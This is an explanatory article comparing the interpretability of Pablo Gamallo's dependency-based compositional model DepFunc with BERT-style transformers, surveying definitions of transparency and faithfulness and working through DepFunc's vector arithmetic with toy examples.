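# Interpretability of syntax-structured language models compared with transformers

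## The claim and the two kinds of model

Computer models of language represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers, but they differ in how they combine those numbers to represent a sentence. A syntax-structured model starts from a grammatical analysis, which identifies the subject, the object and so on, and combines the words' numbers according to that analysis. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, needs no such analysis. It repeatedly updates each word's numbers with information from the other words through a mechanism called attention, and training on large amounts of text determines how it combines that information.

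Some linguists and computer scientists hold that the inner workings of grammar-based models are easier to understand than those of transformers. The best-known version of this view comes from Pablo Gamallo, a computational linguist at the University of Santiago de Compostela. In 2023 Gamallo compared a grammar-based model with BERT, an early transformer, and concluded that the grammar-based model did about as well and was more transparent. Transparency here means that a person can follow the model from its own structure, without a second method to explain it. It is one form of interpretability, the broader term for how well people can understand how a model produces its outputs.

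### Word vectors and the problem of order

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. Word vectors are based on the distributional hypothesis, an old idea in linguistics that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. The linguist J. R. Firth put it as "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark, 2010) gives a minimal example, which counts how often *eat*, *sleep* and *run* occur in the context of *dog* in some text. If the counts are 6, 5 and 7, the vector for *dog* is (6, 5, 7). *Cat* will have similar counts, since cats also eat, sleep and run, so its vector will be close to that of *dog*, while the vector for *treaty* will be farther away. The distance between vectors then serves as a measure of difference in meaning. Vectors used in practice have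 hundreds or thousands of numbers, and many come from training a neural network instead of counting.

A vector like this is static, so *ball* has the same vector whether the text is about cricket or dancing. A contextualized vector represents a word as used in a particular sentence. *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge* (2020) contrasts older systems such as word2vec, which combine all of a word's senses in a single vector, with newer ones that compute a separate vector for each use. Gamallo's model and BERT both produce contextualized vectors, so they can be compared.

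Whole sentences are harder because most of them never occur twice, so there are no contexts to count. A sentence's vector has to be built from the vectors of its words, most simply by adding them. *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition* (Mitchell and Lapata, 2008) gives a made-up example with five context words, where *horse* is (0, 6, 2, 10, 4) and *run* is (1, 8, 4, 4, 0). The sum is (1, 14, 6, 14, 4), whichever word comes first. Gamallo's example sentences, "Federer beat Nadal" and "Nadal beat Federer", therefore get identical vectors, although the winner is different. Averaging the vectors or multiplying them position by position has the same defect.

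A good method has to represent "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" differently, to record who did what, while still showing that both sentences involve the same two people. Mitchell and Lapata note that a network can fail to show they are the same people if it gives John as subject and John as object unrelated vectors.

### Composition and dependency trees

The principle of compositionality is linguists' standard account of how sentences get their meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what the whole expression means. The two Federer sentences have the same constituents, so the difference between them must come from their structure, which addition discards.

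The principle is often named after the logician Gottlob Frege, though scholars disagree about how much of it he held. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, credit the modern form to Richard Montague, who argued around 1970 that natural languages do not differ in any theoretically important way from the artificial languages of logic. The main argument for the principle is that people understand new sentences. Someone who knows what "the kitten sleeps" means, and how puppies relate to kittens, also knows what "the puppy sleeps" means. Idioms such as "pull strings" are the usual counterexample. Ambiguity is also a problem. In "I saw a crane pick up a steel beam", readers use the rest of the sentence to work out that the crane is a machine and not a bird.

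Compositionality alone is a weak requirement. Nefdt and Potts cite Wlodek Zadrozny's formal result that any assignment of meanings can be recast as a compositional one if the meanings are allowed to be abstract enough. So a model can be compositional and still be hard to follow. Nefdt and Potts also distinguish a system that computes meanings part by part from one whose outputs only look as if it did. They think large language models do compute part by part, at least in some instances, and learned to do so from text alone. If that is right, the two kinds of model differ less in whether they compose meanings than in whether someone specified the steps in advance.

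A designer needs the structure in explicit form to write the steps down, and dependency trees are a common choice. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Dependency Parsing*, describe them as labelled links between words, each running from a head to a dependent. One word, the root, has no head, while every other word has exactly one head and a single path leading to it from the root. In "Federer beat Nadal" the root is *beat*, with a link labelled "subject" to *Federer* and a link labelled "object" to *Nadal*. In "Nadal beat Federer" the two names swap labels, so the tree keeps the information that the sum had lost.

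A program called a parser produces the tree. Parsers usually learn from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with trees that human annotators have drawn or corrected. Many treebanks follow a shared standard, Universal Dependencies, which defines 37 relations. Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks* lists 339 treebanks in 186 languages for the November 2025 release. Parsers make mistakes, and in one popular design, which Jurafsky and Martin describe in detail, a trained classifier picks one step at a time and cannot go back to correct a wrong choice, so the finished tree is wrong too. A model that follows a tree may be transparent from the tree onward, but in many systems the parser is itself a neural network, which may be no easier to read than a transformer.

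### From vector arithmetic to transformers

Compositional distributional semantics tries to combine word vectors with the principle of composition. Mitchell and Lapata's 2008 paper gave it a general framework, in which the vector for a phrase could depend on its two words, the grammatical relation between them and background knowledge. To see how well simple arithmetic would work, they concentrated on versions that used only the two words and ignored grammar, and compared the results with people's ratings of how similar two short sentences were. Multiplication did better than addition because it picks out what the two words have in common, while addition includes everything from both.

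The same year, Erk and Padó (2008) argued in *A Structured Vector Space Model for Word Meaning in Context* that this could not be right. In "a horse draws", *draw* means something like pull; in "draw a horse", it means sketch, though only the relation between the words has changed. They therefore gave each word several vectors, one for the word itself and one for each relation it can enter into. The relation vectors represent the word's selectional preferences and are built from the words that occur in that relation to it in a large collection of text. In "catch a ball", the verbs that commonly take *ball* as their object shift the vector for *catch* towards grabbing and away from catching a disease. The nouns that *catch* commonly takes as objects shift the vector for *ball* towards the round object and away from the dance. The output is two adjusted vectors, one per word. Erk and Padó doubted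 that a single vector of fixed length could hold the structure of a sentence, since sentences have no maximum length.

Others built the grammar into the mathematics. Coecke and colleagues used a relative of categorial grammar, a family of grammars in which every word has a type that states what it must combine with. A transitive verb needs a noun on its left and another on its right to make a sentence. In these models a noun is a vector, but a verb or an adjective is a tensor, a larger table of numbers that acts on the vectors of the words it combines with and produces the vector for the phrase. All sentences are represented in the same space, so any two can be compared, whatever their grammar. Coecke and colleagues left implementation for later, and the size of the tensors turned out to be an obstacle. Gamallo (2019), in *A dependency-based approach to word contextualization using compositional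 distributional semantics*, pointed out that if nouns have 500 numbers each, an adjective needs 500 × 500, or 250,000, and a transitive verb needs 125 million. The verb in "children eat meat" and the verb in "children eat" would also need separate tables, which would lose the obvious relation between them.

Gamallo extended Erk and Padó's method of mutual adjustment from pairs of words to sentences by applying it link by link through the dependency tree. Every word remains an ordinary vector. The 2019 experiments still compared this approach mostly with models from the same tradition, such as tensor models and a small neural network.

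By then much of the field had moved to transformers, which researchers at Google had introduced in 2017. A transformer starts with a static vector for each word and adds a vector for the word's position in the sentence. In each layer, several attention heads compute how much each word should draw from every other word, and the layer updates the vectors accordingly. The last layer produces a contextualized vector for each word. Because position is included from the start, a transformer can distinguish the two Federer sentences, so the objection to adding vectors does not apply to it. But no part of the design is labeled "subject" or "object". If the network represents these roles, it does so in numbers learned during training.

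BERT, which Google released in 2018, encodes text and does not generate it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Masked Language Models* that it learns by guessing hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. Today's large language models are also stacks of attention layers that produce contextualized vectors, and they also learn by predicting words. However, most of them predict the next word only from the preceding ones, which allows them to generate text. They are also far larger, and their developers train them further to follow instructions. Findings about attention in BERT are therefore relevant to current models, but they are weaker evidence of what a much larger network has learned to do with the same parts.

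### What Gamallo claimed and what the experiment measured

*Contextualized Word Senses* (Gamallo, 2023), a preprint published the same year in *Linguistics Vanguard*, compares Gamallo's compositional program, DepFunc, with several BERT-type models. The abstracts of both versions present the method as transparent and interpretable. The models estimated the similarity of pairs of short subject-verb-object sentences in English, Portuguese, Spanish and Galician, and were scored by how closely their estimates agreed with people's. In the preprint, Gamallo concludes that the compositional model performs "very competitively" against the transformer while using "a more transparent linguistic architecture", with far fewer parameters and a smaller training corpus.

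This is two claims, one about accuracy and one about transparency. The experiment tested accuracy, and DepFunc was slightly more accurate on average, though not in every language. It did not test transparency, since nobody had to predict what either model would answer, explain an answer, or find the cause of an error.

Gamallo supports the second claim with an argument from design. Each step in DepFunc corresponds to something linguists have a name for, such as a word, a relation, or the class of words that can fill a position. The large version of BERT has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. Gamallo counts 1,178 vectors for a single word in a sentence and 5,890 for the five words of "Give me love not money", with no clear indication of what linguistic information any of them holds. The arithmetic is correct, and the contrast in design is real and gives some reason to expect that DepFunc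 is easier to follow. But the number of vectors doesn't measure how well people can understand a model, and a short chain of well-named steps can still operate on vectors that nobody can read. A separate test is needed to find out whether a person who looks at DepFunc's workings can say why it rated two sentences as similar.

The accuracy result cannot fill that gap, because a model can match BERT and be just as opaque. Accuracy still matters to the argument, since people put up with opaque models because they work best. If a readable model worked equally well, there would be little reason to use an opaque one, and anyone who has to account for a model's outputs would do better to build readable models from the start. Otherwise, the effort would be better spent on learning to read the transformers people already use.

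The evidence available in 2023 does not settle the choice between the two approaches. DepFunc could handle only sentences of a few fixed patterns and was not built to generate text, and Gamallo grants that neural networks do better than symbolic models on many language tasks. Gamallo also describes testing neural networks for hidden linguistic knowledge as complementary to building explicit models. Plans for future work include a hybrid, a transformer with explicit linguistic information built into its attention mechanism.

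## What it means for a language model to be transparent

Gamallo claims that a grammar-based model is more transparent than BERT. Testing this claim requires a definition of "transparent". Researchers have proposed several, and a model can be transparent under one definition but not another.

In the tree for "Federer beat Nadal", a link labelled "object" runs from *beat* to *Nadal*. DepFunc uses the label to choose which stored selectional preferences to adjust the two words' vectors with, so the usual objects of *beat* shift the vector for *Nadal*. Anyone who sees the labelled link knows which two words the model combined and which relation it assumed between them. Whether that is enough to call the step transparent depends on the definition of transparency.

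### The whole model, its parts and its training

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized papers for calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which conveys something useful about a trained model without necessarily revealing how it works. Lipton also identified three senses of transparency.

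Simulatability is the strictest kind of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and, given an input, work through every calculation in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is vague, though Lipton notes that human capacity is so limited that people would disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude. A large model can also require little work for each output. For example, a decision tree, a flow chart of questions, may have thousands of branches but need only a dozen questions to classify any one case.

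A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs are not decomposable, and even readable parameters can be misleading. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

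Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a single solution. Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

The "object" link meets some of these criteria better than others. A reader can understand the tree for a three-word sentence at a glance, but the arithmetic is harder to follow. If each word has 500 numbers, a person with a calculator could multiply two vectors position by position in an hour or two but would learn little from it, and nobody could hold the stored vectors for a whole vocabulary in mind. The link's label is decomposable, but the 500 numbers are decomposable only if each of them means something. If the vectors come from counting words, their training is fully transparent, since the same text always gives the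 same counts. The label has no such guarantee if the parser is a neural network.

Lipton found a similar split between linear models and deep networks. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but they stop being simulatable when they have too many inputs. They also often need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well as networks, which can start from words or pixels that people recognise. A compact network may even be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules. Lipton concluded that any claim about interpretability should specify what the term means. Gamallo's argument, which is based on the design of DepFunc, is closest to a claim of decomposability.

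Later papers have kept Lipton's terms but changed their meanings. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three senses as nested levels, so a simulatable model must also be decomposable and algorithmically transparent. In Lipton's usage, a model can be simulatable without being algorithmically transparent. For example, a person could work through a tiny neural network by hand even if nobody could guarantee in advance that its training would succeed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" for models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. BERT arguably meets this definition, since anyone can download its code and trained weights.

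### The rule, the code and the run

Philosophers of science have faced the same problem with the software scientists use. Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022), distinguishes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on particular hardware and data. Creel recommends aiming for whichever form is most useful for the task.

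A program can have one form of transparency without the others. *Contextual Trust* (2023) explains that programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways, so someone who knows the algorithm may still not know what is in the code. Neither the algorithm nor the code includes the input data or the state of the machine. In Creel's example, cosmic rays have corrupted a detector, and scientists may be able to find the fault only with access to the hardware. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) discusses the program that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used to prove the four-colour theorem, which concerns how many colours a map needs. The program's rules and code were intelligible, but no human could survey the whole computation.

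For the "object" link, functional transparency means knowing the rule that the link triggers. Structural transparency includes knowing what the program does when it has no stored objects for a rare verb. Run transparency means knowing which label the parser produced and which text supplied the stored vectors. If that text contained many recipes, the most common objects of *beat* would be eggs and cream, and the model would shift *Nadal* towards food. Only someone who looked at the data could explain this odd result, because the rule would be sound and the code would have no bugs.

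Engineers know the formula for a transformer's attention, can read a published model's code and can record every number it produces on a given sentence. But they mostly lack an account of the procedure that the trained model carries out, and more code or numbers would not provide one. Such an account is closest to what Creel calls functional transparency.

### Built-in explanations and the question of faithfulness

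In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes an influential case for building readable models from the start, arguing that post-hoc explanations cannot be fully accurate. Such an explanation is typically a second model that imitates the first. If it matched the original completely, the original would be unnecessary. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which.

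An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misrepresent how the model produced them. Rudin considers a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again from their age and criminal history, without using race. Because both correlate with race in the data, a second model could reproduce many of the predictions from race alone. Used as an explanation, the second model would wrongly suggest that the first expects someone to be arrested because they are black. Rudin instead recommends models with a constrained form that serve as their own explanations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the policy Rudin drew from this, that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

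Rudin also calls it a myth that models must sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions. But this evidence comes mostly from structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past crimes. A word vector may have no such features, so the result does not automatically carry over to language.

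According to Rudin, interpretability has no all-purpose definition, and models fall on a spectrum from fully transparent to only lightly constrained in form, for instance by knowledge of the subject. A model that follows a parse tree belongs on that spectrum because its form reflects knowledge of grammar, but its position depends on what its steps do. Rudin also points out that saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier without showing what it does with them, so the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look almost the same for one photograph. Similarly, the "object" link shows that *beat* and *Nadal* were combined but not what the combination produced.

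In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The two are often confused in such arguments. Their worst case is a judge who receives a prediction about a defendant with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and relies on it.

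They also respond directly to Rudin, arguing that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing and that explanations from such models should meet the same standards as post-hoc ones. They point out that researchers had called attention inherently interpretable before experiments cast doubt on it.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as the explanation. An explanation cannot be unfaithful if it is the whole model, such as three rules that a person can read in full. But a description of one part of the model can be unfaithful, whether it is a sentence such as "This step moves *Nadal* towards the kinds of things people beat" or a label such as "object". Rudin's argument therefore applies to the arithmetic in DepFunc, but not to the words people use to describe it.

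Asking people whether an explanation seems right does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor does it prove faithfulness if users perform better with the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Explanations should not be judged against the correct answer either, because a faithful explanation of an error has to include the error. If the parser wrongly labels *Nadal* as the subject, a faithful explanation must include that label.

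Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rely on three assumptions, none of which they endorse outright:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.

The assumption about two models looks especially doubtful here, because DepFunc and BERT could give every pair of sentences the same similarity score but compute it differently.

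A test of an explanation is useful only if the explanation can fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this a condition, and cites earlier work on explanation methods that give the same output even after the model's weights are randomised. Such methods cannot be explaining the model. A comparable check on the "object" link would be to change the label to "subject", run the model again and see whether the vectors change. If they don't, the label played no part in the computation. Passing this check would still not show that the explanation is completely faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can be. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs.

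### Diagrams and the functions that fill them

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) takes a more formal approach. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) The paper comes from researchers at the quantum computing company Quantinuum, including Bob Coecke and Stephen Clark, who co-wrote the 2010 paper that built grammar into the mathematics of word vectors. It describes a model as a diagram plus the functions that fill it. The wires in the diagram carry values, and the boxes turn incoming values into outgoing ones. The diagram alone does not fix what each box computes, so designers can fill the same diagram with neural networks or with quantum circuits.

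An interpretation assigns human terms to parts of the model. An abstract interpretation labels the wires and boxes, such as labeling one wire "brightness". A concrete interpretation also gives meaning to the values, such as 0 for dark and 1 for bright on that wire. The two must agree wherever they cover the same part.

Their worked example predicts how slippery the ground outside a house will be. The season affects both the rainfall and the use of a sprinkler, these two determine how wet the ground is, and the wetness determines how slippery it is. The abstract interpretation consists of the names of those five quantities and of the four functions that connect them. The concrete interpretation adds that 1 on the sprinkler wire means "on" and that a positive number on the rain wire is an amount in millimetres. The meaning of a value depends on its wire, so 0.5 could be a brightness on one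 wire and a size on another.

Transformers fit this scheme too. Tull and colleagues draw one as a diagram in which words enter at the bottom, become vectors and pass through attention heads. The words have a concrete interpretation, but the spaces inside the attention heads have no fixed meaning by default, although researchers may find one for some of them after training. In the grammar-based models that Tull and colleagues discuss, more of the diagram has a meaning from the start. One type of wire stands for nouns, each word's box for that word's meaning, and the connections for grammatical relations. This gives the model an abstract interpretation, but a concrete one requires something extra, such as a space whose dimensions represent colour, taste and texture.

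The same applies to the "object" link. Its label is an abstract interpretation that a reader who knows some grammar can use immediately. But if the model then produces the vector (6, 4) for *Nadal*, the reader can't tell from the label what 6 or 4 means.

Tull and colleagues say that a diagram does not make a model interpretable, because the interpretation is additional information that someone has to supply. They treat size as a separate matter, so a huge rule-based system with a meaning for every part is interpretable in their sense, even if people need software to navigate it. Lipton would deny that the same system is simulatable. When every part of a model has an interpretation, people can also use the diagram to explain the model's outputs.

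Their definition allows an abstract interpretation to exist without a concrete one. Such an interpretation is only a set of names, so a box can have a sensible name and still do something else.

### Checking labels against functions

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, build on this account and try to close the gap. They start with two ways to explain a part of a model, which are to name it based on its place in the structure or to study what it computes and describe that. They consider an interpretation valid only if both ways lead to the same explanation.

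Neither behaviour nor structure is enough on its own to explain a model. An explanation based only on behaviour may be identical for two models that reach the same outputs by different means. One based only on structure gives the model's parts labels that "may not reflect their actual function". Two parts that do the same thing can get different labels, and a reader will assume that the difference matters.

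A model with this fault is easy to construct. Suppose a program parses a sentence and labels every link, but then adds the vectors without using the labels. The two Federer sentences get the same vector, but their trees have "subject" and "object" in different places, so anyone reading the trees would wrongly conclude that the model keeps track of who won. DepFunc differs from this program because it stores different vectors for subjects and objects, but one has to look at the computation to know that, since both would produce the same trees.

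Agreement alone is a weak condition. "A mathematical function" is a true description of any box and a useless one. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add compositional faithfulness, which requires that someone could rebuild each part's function from its explanation, to within a tolerance. If *f* is the function inside a box and *f\** is the function rebuilt from the explanation, the condition is

d(*f*, *f\**) ≤ ε

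where d measures how far apart the functions are and ε is the largest error the user will accept. The user also chooses the inputs over which to measure d. These might be ordinary sentences, or the altered inputs of an experiment that tests cause and effect.

Suppose the box for "object" multiplies the vector for *Nadal*, (2, 4), position by position with a stored vector for the usual objects of *beat*, (3, 1), to give (6, 4). A reader who knows only the label could not work out this result, because many different functions could be labelled "object". A reader who guessed that the box averages the two vectors would get (2.5, 2.5), which is about 3.8 from the true result and outside a tolerance of 1. A reader who was told that the box multiplies by the summed vectors of the usual objects could get the correct result, provided they also had the stored vectors.

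The condition applies to each part because a correct overall output is weak evidence that the steps are correct. Gauderis and colleagues use "behavioural faithfulness" for an explanation that matches only the model's outputs, and "explanatory faithfulness" for one whose intermediate steps match as well. Someone who can rebuild every part exactly can rebuild the whole by joining the parts as the diagram shows. This is less certain with a tolerance above zero, because small errors at each link could add up over a long sentence.

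When several explanations pass, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. They measure length in bits, following the principle of minimum description length, under which the best account of some data is the one that takes the least space to write down in full. The total is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring, the functions in the boxes, and the connections between those functions and concepts that a person already has.

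They use the example of a small classifier that takes 64 input features and identifies an animal and its colour. Each number uses 8 bits, and each box or wire uses 16. A version with a single box, one wire in and one wire out needs 4 × 64 numbers and three diagram elements, or 2,096 bits. A version with separate boxes for animal and colour that share an intermediate result needs 1,824. Removing the connection between that shared result and the colour box reduces the total to 1,744. This last diagram is the shortest and the easiest to follow, because it shows that colour and animal are separate questions.

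The same way of counting bits applies to grammar-based models. Specifying "object" among the 37 relations of Universal Dependencies takes a little over five bits. At 8 bits per number, the stored vector that the label points to takes 4,000 bits if it has 500 numbers. The label is short mainly because it leaves out nearly everything the box uses. In a tensor model, the 125 million numbers for one transitive verb take a billion bits, even though the diagram around it is simple.

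The weak point is the effort needed to connect functions to human concepts, which depends on the person and has no figure in the worked example. To address this, Gauderis and colleagues conjecture that most of the important behaviour of a capable model is humanly understandable, so compressing a model should tend to reveal parts that people recognise. They call this explanatory optimism and acknowledge that it may fail for a given model. A low bit count is therefore a reason to expect that people will understand an explanation, but only a study of people can confirm that they do.

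### Transparent to whom

A linguist will get something different out of a dependency tree than someone with no training in linguistics. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) includes this dependence on the user in its definition of interpretability. It defines a model as interpretable for a particular person if the model satisfies four conditions, called symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a change of description.

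A person can predict a model if they can translate its input into familiar terms, work out the answer in their head, and always get the same result as running the model and translating its output. Barbiero and colleagues consider this necessary for transparency but not sufficient. It is also impossible to check for every input, since even a black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30.

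The other conditions address these problems. The input must be compressible into a much smaller summary that contains everything relevant to the output. The concepts in that summary must mean the same to the model's user as they do in the model, just as translating "black" as *noir*, but not as *un*, preserves its meaning. Finally, the computation must have a form that the user can reason with. In the paper's example, a model responds when exactly one of two inputs is on. A student who thinks only in weighted sums cannot reproduce that pattern, but a researcher who also thinks in functions that bend at a threshold can, so the model is interpretable to the researcher and not to the student.

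Two of these conditions are a problem for the "object" label. A tree is not a sufficient summary, because a similarity score still depends on the word vectors even when the tree is known. The label also may not match the reader's concept. A tennis fan might take "object" to mean the player who lost, which is right for "Federer beat Nadal". But in "Nadal was beaten by Federer", a parser that follows Universal Dependencies labels *Nadal* as a kind of subject, although Nadal still lost. A linguist would expect this, and so would interpret the label more accurately.

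Few trained networks could satisfy all four conditions. Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for separating a network's internal vectors into individual features. Barbiero and colleagues themselves exclude them when an arbitrary network connects the features to the output, and they also exclude decision trees that work on raw pixels. Gauderis and colleagues object that the conditions suit the design of new models but are hard to apply to existing black boxes, which are not guaranteed to meet them. They prefer a continuous scale on which every model has a place.

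The scale is more useful than the test for comparing DepFunc with BERT, because both models fail the test and so it cannot rank them. But Barbiero and colleagues are right that anyone ranking the models has to specify who the reader is. Their framework takes the user's ways of reasoning as given, and in practice someone would have to study users to learn them.

The definitions also call for different kinds of evidence, and only some of it can come from inspecting a model's design.

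| Sense | Source | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Lipton | People work out the model's output by hand in a reasonable time |
| Decomposability | Lipton | A meaning for every input, parameter and calculation, including the numbers in the vectors |
| Algorithmic transparency | Lipton | A proof about how training behaves |
| Functional transparency | *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* | A correct account of the algorithm |
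| Structural transparency | *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* | Code that people can read and trace to the algorithm |
| Run transparency | *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* | Records of the actual run, its data and its hardware |
| Inherent interpretability | Rudin | A constrained form that is useful to someone or reflects knowledge of the subject |
| Faithfulness | Jacovi and Goldberg | Tests on the model that the explanation could fail, without human ratings |
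| Plausibility | Jacovi and Goldberg | People's judgements of how convincing the explanation is |
| Abstract interpretation | Tull and colleagues | A human term for each wire and box |
| Concrete interpretation | Tull and colleagues | A meaning for the values on each wire |
| Compositional faithfulness | Gauderis and colleagues | Each part's function, rebuilt from its explanation and compared with the original |
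| Short description length | Gauderis and colleagues | A count of bits for the diagram and its functions, plus an estimate of how hard they are to relate to human concepts |
| Interpretability for a given user | Barbiero and colleagues | Knowledge of how that user reasons, and a check of all four symmetries |

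## How word vectors are combined along a dependency tree

For a link such as "object", DepFunc does a short calculation that can be done by hand if the vectors are small. Gamallo (2021) sets out the steps in *Compositional Distributional Semantics with Syntactic Dependencies and Selectional Preferences*, but leaves out one formula that appears in Gamallo's 2019 article, the first full description of the program.

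### From the sentence to the static vectors

Given the sentence "the company fired the employee", DepFunc keeps only the content words *company*, *fire* and *employee*, in their dictionary forms. A rule-based parser called DepPattern links *fire* to *company* as its subject and to *employee* as its object. DepFunc then looks up a static vector for each word.

Gamallo built these vectors by running the parser over Wikipedia, which has more than 2.5 billion words in English, and counting how often each word occurred in each grammatical position. One number in the vector for *horse* might be how often *horse* was the subject of *run*. In the 2019 experiments, Gamallo kept only the 500 contexts most strongly associated with each word, which amounts to setting the rest to zero. A verb had about 140,000 possible contexts.

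Nouns and verbs have different kinds of context. A noun can be the subject of *run*, while a verb can have *horse* as its subject. Multiplying a noun's vector by a verb's would therefore pair unrelated counts, so DepFunc cannot combine *catch* with *ball* directly. Instead, it uses selectional preferences to build a substitute vector for *ball* that has verb contexts and one for *catch* that has noun contexts.

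### How one link changes two words

DepFunc represents *ball* among the verbs by adding up the vectors of verbs that take *ball* as their object, such as *throw*, *grasp* and *toss*. The sum describes the sort of thing people do to balls. Likewise, it represents *catch* among the nouns by adding up the vectors of nouns that occur as the object of *catch*. Gamallo calls each of these sets of words a paradigmatic class, meaning that its members could replace one another in the same position.

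Every link then leads to two calculations. For a link with relation *r* from a head *x* to a dependent *y*, they are:

*x*′ = *x* ⊙ (sum of the vectors of the heads that occur with *y* in relation *r*)

*y*′ = *y* ⊙ (sum of the vectors of the dependents that occur with *x* in relation *r*)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying position by position. Gamallo calls the first calculation the head function and the second the dependent function. The definitions also allow addition, but the 2021 experiments use multiplication.

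Suppose verbs have only two dimensions, one for objects that people hold and one for illnesses, and that *catch* is (3, 2). The held-things dimension then makes up 60% of its total. The numbers for the class are also invented:

| Verb that takes *ball* as object | Held things | Illness |
|---|---|---|
| *throw* | 4 | 0 |
| *grasp* | 5 | 0 |
| *toss* | 3 | 1 |
| Sum | 12 | 1 |

Multiplying (3, 2) by (12, 1) gives (36, 2), which raises the first dimension's share to about 95% and almost removes the sense of catching a disease.

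Programs usually compare two such vectors by their cosine, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and, for vectors of counts, 0 if they have no context in common. Erk and Padó (2009), in *Paraphrase assessment in structured vector space*, point out that *grab* can replace *catch* in "catch a ball" but not in "catch a cold". If *grab* is (5, 0), its cosine with *catch* alone is 0.83. Combining *catch* with *ball* raises the cosine above 0.99. If the vectors of the verbs that take *cold* as their object sum to (1, 9), combining *catch* with *cold* gives (3, 18), and the cosine with *grab* falls to 0.16.

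On the other side of the link, Gamallo's 2023 preprint lists *train*, *fish*, *cat* and *thief* as typical objects of *catch*. Suppose the first dimension of each vector represents physical things and the second represents social events, *ball* is (4, 3), and the four nouns sum to (15, 0). Multiplying these vectors component by component gives (60, 0), which removes the dance sense of *ball* completely, and no later step can restore it.

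A reader can work backwards through this arithmetic. The 36 in the new vector for *catch* is 3 × (4 + 5 + 3), so *grasp* supplied five twelfths of it. In *Comparing Dependency-based Compositional Models with Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Gamallo, de Prada Corral and Garcia call the vectors transparent because one can trace which grammatical contexts mattered most in building them. This is possible because the vectors come from counts. The same paper also tries DepFunc with neural network vectors, whose 300 dimensions have no names. Addition worked better than multiplication for these vectors. A reader could still see which words went into the class, but not what the sum represented.

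Someone who reads the list of words in a class can also see where it mixes senses, and can guess which sentences this will affect. Trains and thieves are both objects of *catch*, but people catch them in different senses. Gamallo's examples of nouns that can be the subject of *fire* are *manager*, *director* and *police*, and *police* is probably there because police fire guns. DepFunc does not sort the words in a class by sense before adding up their vectors.

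The method also has small side effects. In Gamallo's toy example for "red car", *red* occurs 5 times with *car*, 2 with *pencil*, once with *idea* and 2 with *book*. The only other adjective that occurs with *car* is *white*, whose counts with the same four nouns are 2, 0, 0 and 1. Multiplying the two vectors component by component gives (10, 0, 0, 2). This removes *idea*, and with it the political sense of *red*, as intended. But it also removes *pencil*, only because the toy data contain no white pencils, even though a pencil is red in the same way a car is.

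### Two links and the order between them

"The company fired the employee" has two dependency links, and both involve *fire*. DepFunc processes them one at a time and uses the results of the first in the second. It can start with the subject, which Gamallo calls the left-to-right direction, or with the object, which is right-to-left.

If DepFunc begins with the subject, it first adjusts the vectors for *company* and *fire* to each other. The vector for *company* is then final, and it reflects the firing but not who lost their job. Gamallo describes it as not fully contextualized. DepFunc adjusts *employee* next, so its vector reflects both other words. If DepFunc begins with the object, *employee* is only partly contextualized and the vector for *company* reflects both other words.

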